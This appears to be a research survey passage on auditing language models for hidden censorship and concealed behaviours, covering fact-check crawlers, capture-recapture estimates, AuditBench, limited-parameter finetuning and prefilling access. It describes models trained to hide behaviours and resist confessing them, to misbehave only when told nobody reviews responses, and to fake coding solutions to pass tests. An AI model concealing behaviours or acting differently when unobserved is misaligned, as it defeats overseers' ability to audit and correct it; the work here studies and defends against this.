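Lack of knowledge explains only some of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's false answers. Across ten answers to each question, the model normally gave 26% of the facts, but it gave 73% after training on examples of honesty unrelated to these subjects. Those examples didn't contain the missing facts, so the model must have learned many of them earlier.

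### Recognising its own false answers

A model that knows the facts may also be able to tell when its answer is false. Casademunt and colleagues showed the two Qwen3 models their own answers as if another model had written them, and asked whether they were accurate:

| | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| False answers correctly flagged | 80.9% | 95.5% |
| Truthful answers wrongly flagged | 8.3% | 29.0% |
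| Balanced accuracy | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| Balanced accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini on the same answers | 91.8% | 96.3% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on false and truthful answers, so guessing would score 50%. Qwen3-32B came close to GPT-4.1-mini, which had no censorship training. When the researchers instead asked the models directly whether their last response contained inaccurate or biased statements, balanced accuracy fell to 75.3% for Qwen3-32B and 34.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

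Having a model classify its finished answers is more promising than having it predict its own behaviour, which Blandfort and Pawar found models do badly. Classification requires knowledge of the subject but not of the model's own habits, so an auditor could use the tested model as a first judge of its own answers.

The results would probably be worse in a crawl. Casademunt and colleagues left out answers on which their measures of honesty disagreed, and these are likely to be the hardest to classify. A crawl would also include many ordinary subjects. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are false. At its measured rates, Qwen3-32B would flag 81 of them and about 75 of the 900 truthful ones, so nearly half its flags would be false alarms.

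### A crawler that checks facts

Casademunt and colleagues' method could replace the crawler's refusal check. The crawler would collect terms as before, but for each term it would write factual questions and build a list of reference facts. The tested model would answer the questions without a prefill, and a judge would mark each fact as mentioned, omitted or contradicted.

One of Casademunt and colleagues' questions asks why China detained Liu Xiaobo in late 2008. Their reference facts include these six:

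- Liu was one of the main drafters of Charter 08.
- The authorities detained him for drafting and promoting it.
- They charged him with "inciting subversion of state power".
- The charter called for democratic freedoms.
- It criticised the Party's authoritarian rule.
- It took its inspiration from Czechoslovakia's Charter 77.

The two checks would treat these invented answers very differently:

| Invented answer | Refusal check | Mentioned | Contradicted | Omitted |
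|---|---|---|---|---|
| I can't discuss this subject. | Flagged | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| He broke Chinese law, and the authorities handled his case properly. | Passed | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| The police detained him for tax evasion. | Passed | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| He had helped to write Charter 08, which called for democracy, and this led to his detention. | Passed | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Checking for contradictions detects the false claim about tax evasion but misses the answer about breaking the law, which is the most typical example of slant and is detectable only from its omissions. The last answer is honest but also omits half the facts, so the crawler needs a baseline for how many omissions are normal.

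The crawler could check this by asking a matched question about Václav Havel, whom Czechoslovakia detained in 1977 over Charter 77. Suppose the tested model's answers include 60% of the reference facts about Havel and 10% of those about Liu Xiaobo, while a reference model's answers include 70% and 65%. The tested model's drop is 50 points and the reference model's is 5, a difference of 45 points. The crawler would list Liu if this difference passed a threshold across several questions, or if the tested model repeatedly contradicted the facts.

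The model may have learned more about Havel than about Liu Xiaobo, so the crawler would also need to test for that. It could prefill the answer with "The authorities detained Liu Xiaobo because" and check whether the model continues with Charter 08. If it does, the model had probably learned the reason and withheld it. If it doesn't, the result is inconclusive, because prefilling doesn't recover everything a model has learned.

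### What the fact check would cost

The first new requirement is a trusted reference, because a fact that both the reference model and the tested model leave out never gets on the list. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern in their two Western models, whose share of slanted answers rose from 1.6% in English to 6.4% in Chinese. Building the reference list in English would probably help, though it wouldn't remove a bias that appears in both languages.

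Noels and colleagues asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures, using agreement among the models as the baseline instead of relying on one model. They counted an omission when a model left out an accusation or achievement that at least 80% of the models mentioned. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out such details, which a refusal count would have missed. Short answers may explain some of these omissions, since Wenxiaoyan and Claude both gave short answers and both had high omission rates. For figures born in China, the English answers reached 80% agreement on an alleged crime in only 9 of 57 cases. Agreement is likely to be rarest on disputed subjects, where an auditor needs it most. Most of the models were also Western, so some apparent omissions by the others could be ordinary disagreement.

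The judge can be biased as well, and it's hard to know in which direction. Frank's judge found about three times as much pro-Party evasion as a human did, while Yang and colleagues' main judge found only 44% of the answers that most human reviewers considered slanted. Frank's human reviewers agreed less about wrong facts (a kappa of 0.54) than about propaganda (0.79), even though asking whether an answer contradicts a specific fact sounds more objective.

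Researchers can do without a judge by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to true and false statements. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) pairs 31 true statements on eight sensitive subjects with false ones that a censored model might prefer. An 8-billion-parameter model assigned a higher probability to the true statement that China used the military against protesters in 1989, but not to the true statement that China censors discussion of the massacre. Scoring open-weight models this way takes little compute and is repeatable. However, someone still has to write the statements, and a model may assign a higher probability to a true statement but leave it out of its answer.

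Ordinary ignorance may be the biggest source of false alarms. In Yang and colleagues' study, 84.7% of responses omitted an expected fact or got something wrong, mostly through harmless omission. Western models had these failures slightly more often than Chinese ones, so a crawler that treated every omission as suppression would have flagged the wrong models. False statements were a better clue. Among the responses that failed, 57% of the slanted ones invented or relabelled facts, compared with 13% of the others.

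The fact check would also need many more model calls than the refusal check, about 450 per term instead of about 12. That estimate covers building the list and scoring one set of answers, with six questions per term, 20 reference answers per question and 17 facts to check for each. The fact check also can't fully replace the refusal check, because many restrictions, such as refusing to write a protest flyer or reproduce song lyrics, involve no facts to check.

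### The case for still counting refusals

Some new models still refuse some kinds of request, although the smaller Qwen3.5 models in Frank's study almost never did. The Chinese models in Liu and colleagues' experiment refused most English requests for help with political activity in China. Qwen3.5-397B refused 19% of Casademunt and colleagues' questions, even though the selection favoured questions that models answered falsely. In Yang and colleagues' study, naming a sensitive subject in text instead of showing a picture produced refusals 25% of the time.

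People also agree much more about which answers are refusals than about which are slanted or evasive. Yang and colleagues measured agreement among three human experts on a scale where 1 is perfect, and got 0.97 for refusals but 0.39 for slant. Frank's two reviewers agreed perfectly about refusals but had a kappa of only 0.40 for evasion. An auditor who reports a refusal can publish the prompt and response, and most readers will see the same thing. An auditor who reports slant often has to argue for what the answer should have included.

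Refusal counts depend on what the tester counts as a refusal. Frank's tables give different refusal rates for Phi-4-mini on the Chinese-language prompts, probably because some methods counted evasive answers and others did not. A model can also present a refusal as a technical problem, as GPT-4.1 seemed to do when it called Wikipedia pages too long. García-Ferrero and colleagues used an AI judge instead of a list of refusal phrases because matching phrases misses deflection and propaganda.

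An auditor with a limited budget could run the refusal check on every term and save the fact check for subjects related to those the model refuses. For example, if a model refused to discuss Charter 08, the auditor could check its answers about Liu Xiaobo for slant. The auditor should also fact-check a random sample of the other terms, because a model may slant its answers on a subject without refusing anything related to it.

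## How complete a discovered list can be

A search for refused topics eventually stops finding new ones. The auditor then has to work out whether the list is complete or the method can't find the remaining topics.

Suppose the last 100 terms in a crawl all belonged to topics already on the list. If each term had a 3% chance of revealing a new topic, a run like this would happen only about 5% of the time, so the true chance is probably below 3%. This is a good reason to stop the crawl, but it is weaker evidence that few topics remain, because 30 undiscovered topics that each turn up once in 1,000 terms would together produce a 3% chance. The run also provides no evidence about topics the crawl can never reach.

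### Estimating how many topics are missing

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch a second sample. If half of the second sample has marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. The method is called capture-recapture, and its basic formula is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches and m is the number of fish in both. An auditor could treat two search methods as the two catches.

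The Tulu-3 test offers a way to check this. Of the 36 known topics, the crawler found 30 and plain questions found 28, all of them among the crawler's 30:

N = 30 × 28 / 28 = 30

The estimate implies that the crawler found every topic, although it missed six. The usual formula for the margin of error multiplies by the number of topics that only the second method found, which is zero here, so the margin of error is also zero. The estimate could be right only if Tulu-3 never learned to refuse the six topics the crawler missed.

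The formula assumes that a topic found by one method is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. If that were true here, plain questions would have found about 23 of the crawler's 30 topics and about five that the crawler missed, leaving only one or two that neither method found. There were actually six, probably because both methods rely on the model to describe what it refuses. A second crawl with a different starting phrase would have the same weakness.

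Comparing Tulu-3's answers with those of other models would be a better second catch, because it does not rely on the model to describe itself. Suppose this comparison found 18 of the known topics, 15 of which were among the 30 on the crawler's list. The estimate would be 30 × 18 / 15 = 36, the correct total. Real methods are unlikely to be this independent. For example, an obscure subject may be missing from both the model's description of itself and the auditor's pool of prompts. Shared gaps like this make the estimate too low, so it is a rough minimum.

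### Why a search misses a restriction

The model may be unable to describe the restriction. Gondil measured how often models fail to predict their own refusals. GPT-5.2 refused 55 of 900 requests that it had predicted it would answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 did so only three times. Claude Sonnet 4 usually made the opposite mistake, predicting a refusal and then answering. That mistake would waste a few of a crawler's prompts, but an unexpected refusal could make it miss a topic. Asking for confidence ratings would not have helped much, since GPT-5.2 gave the highest rating to 80% of its wrong predictions.

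Other restrictions appear in only one language, such as GLM-Z1's refusals in Chinese. If such a model named a restricted subject in English, the crawler would write its test requests in English too. The model would probably answer them, and the crawler would drop the term.

A restriction can also depend on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the responses. One version ignored flaws in the user's reasoning, and another left out obvious dangers. The researchers then tried to expose the behaviours with five prefills and five prompts that cast the model as something other than an assistant. Across 100 responses to each, the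 altered models revealed the behaviours no more often than control models that didn't have them. None of these behaviours was a refusal, but a crawler that relies on prefilling could miss a restriction triggered in the same way.

Some restrictions disappear from the list when the crawler merges terms. It can wrongly drop a term as a duplicate, or it can put two different terms under one topic in the final grouping. In the second case, both terms remain in the raw data, but the topic's name may describe only one of them. One example that Rager and colleagues give the language model for this step puts both extortion software and "infiltration tests" under "Cybercrime". Companies pay for infiltration tests to find weaknesses in their own systems, so refusing to discuss them is a different restriction from refusing to help with extortion. Auditors should publish the raw terms so that readers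 can find such cases.

Developers could train a model not to reveal its restrictions. Rager and colleagues acknowledge that publishing their method makes this easier, but they think public awareness matters more. They describe an existing defence against prefilling, in which a model learns to cancel an unsafe response by producing a special marker and then start again. A model trained this way might abandon a prefilled list of forbidden topics, even when run on the auditor's own computer.

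### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) studied how well auditors can find behaviours that models have learned to conceal. They trained 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. They taught half of the models their behaviour with transcripts of conversations that demonstrated it, and the other half with 40,000 invented documents that described it.

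At first, many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked. So the researchers collected prompts and prefills that drew out these admissions, rewrote the responses to remove them, and trained the models on the rewritten responses. Half of the models received a stronger form of this training, which also used the original admissions as examples of what not to write.

An investigator agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The agent could always chat normally with the model, and in most tests it also had one extra tool:

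| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, in batches | 58.0% |
| User sampling, in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in batches | 51.6% |
| Any of these three, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from an automated testing program, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's message instead of the assistant's reply. The batch versions worked much better because another model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time. In two thirds of its runs with the single-prompt version of text completion, the agent never used the tool.

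Sheshadri and colleagues call these three tools "black-box" because they don't examine the model's activations. Tools that used activations helped less. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. One reason is that the agent often failed to interpret the evidence. When features pointed to competitive programming problems, for example, it asked general coding questions and missed that the model was faking solutions to pass tests.

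Success rates averaged 51.3% on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession and 22.2% on transcript-trained models with the stronger version. On this second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. The two groups also learned their behaviours in different ways, so the gap in success rates can't be attributed to training against confession alone. With batch text completion on document-trained models, the stronger training reduced success only from 86.6% to 82.6%. The researchers gave every model some training against confession, so the results do not show how much easier the search would be without any.

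The results for transcript-trained models are less encouraging, but they are more relevant to refusal discovery because developers usually teach refusals with example conversations.

None of the 14 behaviours is a topic restriction. The closest is "Animal Welfare", in which the model withholds information from users who might harm animals, but this is more like a harm refusal because it depends on the user's purpose. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified it in 60 of 64 runs, far above the average for all behaviours. "Anti AI Regulation", which makes the model sceptical about particular laws, is closer to a slanted answer. On the document-trained model with the weaker training, the agent identified it in only one of 16 runs without extra tools. Withheld information is plausibly easier to notice than a slant, but two behaviours are too few for a firm conclusion.

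The success rates aren't reliable estimates of recall for refused topics. Each model had exactly one planted behaviour, the agent knew there was one to find, and it could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. An auditor looking for refused topics doesn't know how many there are, and false entries make the list less useful. The benefit of sending many varied prompts is more likely to apply to refused topics, since a restriction also goes unnoticed until a prompt touches on it.

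User sampling, in which the model writes users' messages, looks especially promising. One behaviour was giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. The model often invented users who said they worked there, which led the agent to the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. A model that learned refusals from example conversations might similarly write the kinds of request it learned to refuse. A crawler could collect the subjects of these messages and test them as usual, without the model having to identify any subject as forbidden.

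### Limited-parameter finetuning

Kane and colleagues test for a suspected behaviour by measuring how readily a model learns it. A model that already behaves that way under some unknown condition may need only a little further training to do so everywhere, while a model without the behaviour needs more.

The difference disappears if training can change every parameter, because both models then learn the behaviour. If it can change too few, neither model learns anything. The researchers therefore update a random fraction p, usually between 3% and 25% of the trainable parameters, and calculate

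R = behaviour score after training a fraction p / behaviour score after training all of them

Suppose an auditor trains a suspect model to refuse requests about a subject. The model then refuses 90% of new requests on that subject if training can change all its parameters, and 72% if training can change only 5% of them. R, the second rate divided by the first, is 0.8. A comparison model trained in the same two ways refuses 90% and 18%, so its R is 0.2. The gap would suggest that the suspect model already had some tendency to refuse before the auditor trained it.

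In one test, the researchers trained Qwen3.6-35B on examples of three kinds of bad behaviour: falsely claiming to have run code, lashing out at users, and recommending hard drugs. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that made this model do the first, but none that made it do the other two. With 5% of the parameters, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and zero for the other two, which matches the search.

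The method also worked on seven AuditBench models with the stronger training against confession. The training examples only had to be related to the hidden behaviour, so those for the animal welfare model, for instance, showed an assistant steering people towards vegan food. However, Kane and colleagues chose these seven models partly because the models showed their behaviours clearly before the test, so subtler behaviours may be harder to detect.

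Limited-parameter finetuning can support a suspicion, but it can't produce a list of topics, because someone has to suspect a behaviour before writing examples of it. Few people would think to write refusals to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall. Testing every possible subject would also take a lot of computation. Two training runs on each of two models for 300 subjects would come to 1,200 runs, and Kane and colleagues' runs on models with around 30 billion parameters took about one GPU-hour each. By comparison, the crawler's refusal check takes about 12 model calls per term.

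No one has tested the method on refusals. Chat models can already refuse requests, so even a model with no restriction on a subject might quickly learn to refuse it. An auditor could check for this problem by also training the suspect model to refuse an innocent subject, such as gardening. Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often their method gives false alarms or misses a behaviour. The method also doesn't identify which language or context triggers the behaviour. For now, it is probably best used on a few subjects that a model lists as forbidden but discusses normally when tested.

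### Which services still allow prefilling

Auditors can always prefill an open-weight model that they run themselves. On commercial services, access has become more limited since Rager and colleagues crawled Claude Haiku 3.5:

| Model or service | Prefilling |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 on Huawei Cloud | Available in August 2026 |
| APIs from DeepSeek, Mistral and Groq | Available according to undated software guides |
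| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Apparently available |
| Claude 4.6 and later models | Not available |
| APIs for OpenAI's models, Gemini and Grok | Not available in 2025 |

The evidence on which services allow prefilling varies in quality. Huawei Cloud (2026) documents the feature directly. LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* gives a working example for DeepSeek's API. MemberJunction's *Assistant Prefill & Stop Sequences Guide* lists Mistral and Groq, but it also lists Anthropic without mentioning the newer models, so it may be out of date.

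According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Opus 4.6 launched without prefilling on 5 February, and Fable 5 has returned an error for prefills since its launch in June. In October, Anthropic warned that prefills written for Haiku 4.5 could fail on Haiku 5.5, which implies that Haiku 4.5 accepts them. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes the same limit on Amazon's and Google's services, so using another company's cloud does not get around it. Anthropic retired Haiku 3.5 from its own API in February, but Amazon and Google still offered it, so repeating the original crawl now depends on those services.

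Even when Claude allowed prefilling, auditors could not use it on the model's real reasoning. Anthropic's older guide *Prefill Claude's response* recommends prefilling to control the format of a reply but excludes extended thinking, Claude's reasoning mode. Fable 5 never returns its raw reasoning, so an auditor can't check whether it skips reasoning on restricted subjects, as DeepSeek's models often do.

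Without prefilling, an auditor misses very little on Tulu-3 but all the China-related refusals on DeepSeek-R1-70B. Rager and colleagues suggest that a crawler could use roleplay or other ways around refusals instead, but they have not tested this. The AuditBench results suggest a wider loss, because the three best tools all require control over text outside the user's message, which an ordinary chat API may not allow. Developers could solve this by giving outside auditors that access privately.

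Fable 5's API marks a refusal when a separate safety classifier has blocked the request, and can give a category such as cybersecurity or biology. This helps auditors separate the classifier's refusals from those the model writes itself.

### A benchmark with secret lists

Researchers have measured the crawler's recall only on Tulu-3, and 36 topics are too few for a precise result. Even if the topics were a random sample, a recall of 0.83 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Training 20 models with 30 secret restrictions each would give 600 topics and reduce the margin to about 3 points, though it would be somewhat larger if topics within a model tend to be found or missed together.

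*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) already uses this kind of test in related work. It reconstructs prompts from a model after unlearning and compares them with the known training targets. For refusal discovery, one team could train the models and another could audit them without seeing the lists. The training team should choose the restricted subjects at random from a large pool of harmless ones, such as lighthouses, cheese-making and medieval music, so that the auditors can't rely on general knowledge of what chatbots refuse.

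Different groups of models could test different reasons for missing a restriction:

| Models | What they would measure |
|---|---|
| Refuse the secret subjects in any setting | Basic recall |
| Refuse them only in one language or with certain system prompts | Whether the search covers enough contexts |
| Give slanted answers on them | Whether the search detects more than refusals |
| Refuse them, with training against disclosure | How much concealment reduces recall |
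| Have no added restrictions | How often the search reports restrictions that aren't there |

The models should also have harmless decoys. If a model refuses to discuss lighthouses, it should answer questions about bridges and harbours, so that an auditor who reports "coastal structures" doesn't get full credit. Other decoys could be subjects the model has learned to describe as forbidden but discusses freely, which would catch an auditor who trusts the model's list without testing it.

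Before the audit, the training team should send each model many requests on every restricted subject and decoy to confirm that it learned the intended behaviour. The Tulu-3 test lacks this step. The team should also test the original model, because it will have restrictions of its own. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their agents could find real problems in Llama that the researchers hadn't planted.

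Suppose a model has 30 secret restrictions and a method reports 40 topics, of which 24 match. Its recall is 24/30, or 0.8, and its precision is 24/40, or 0.6. If the model also refuses new requests about some of the other 16 topics, the benchmark should count those topics as correct in a separate measure of precision. Every method should be allowed the same number of prompts. The benchmark could also check whether capture-recapture estimates come close to the true number of restrictions.

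The results would depend on how the benchmark recognises a refusal. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* uses a list of phrases that includes "I'm sorry", which could also match a sympathetic reply that then answers the question. Fixed phrases may also miss refusals by newer models. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 72% of GPT-4o's 144 refusals without an explanation were identical, while newer models vary their wording and give reasons. When Gondil stopped counting partial refusals as refusals, the measured accuracy of the Claude and GPT models' predictions changed by 15 to 32 percentage points. The benchmark should therefore define a refusal in advance and check its automatic judge against human ratings.

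Adding secret refusals through brief extra training could make them unrealistically easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such training changes only a small part of what a model represents, which may leave clearer traces than ordinary post-training. Researchers could avoid this by adding the refusals to Tulu-3's published training data and repeating its post-training from the start.
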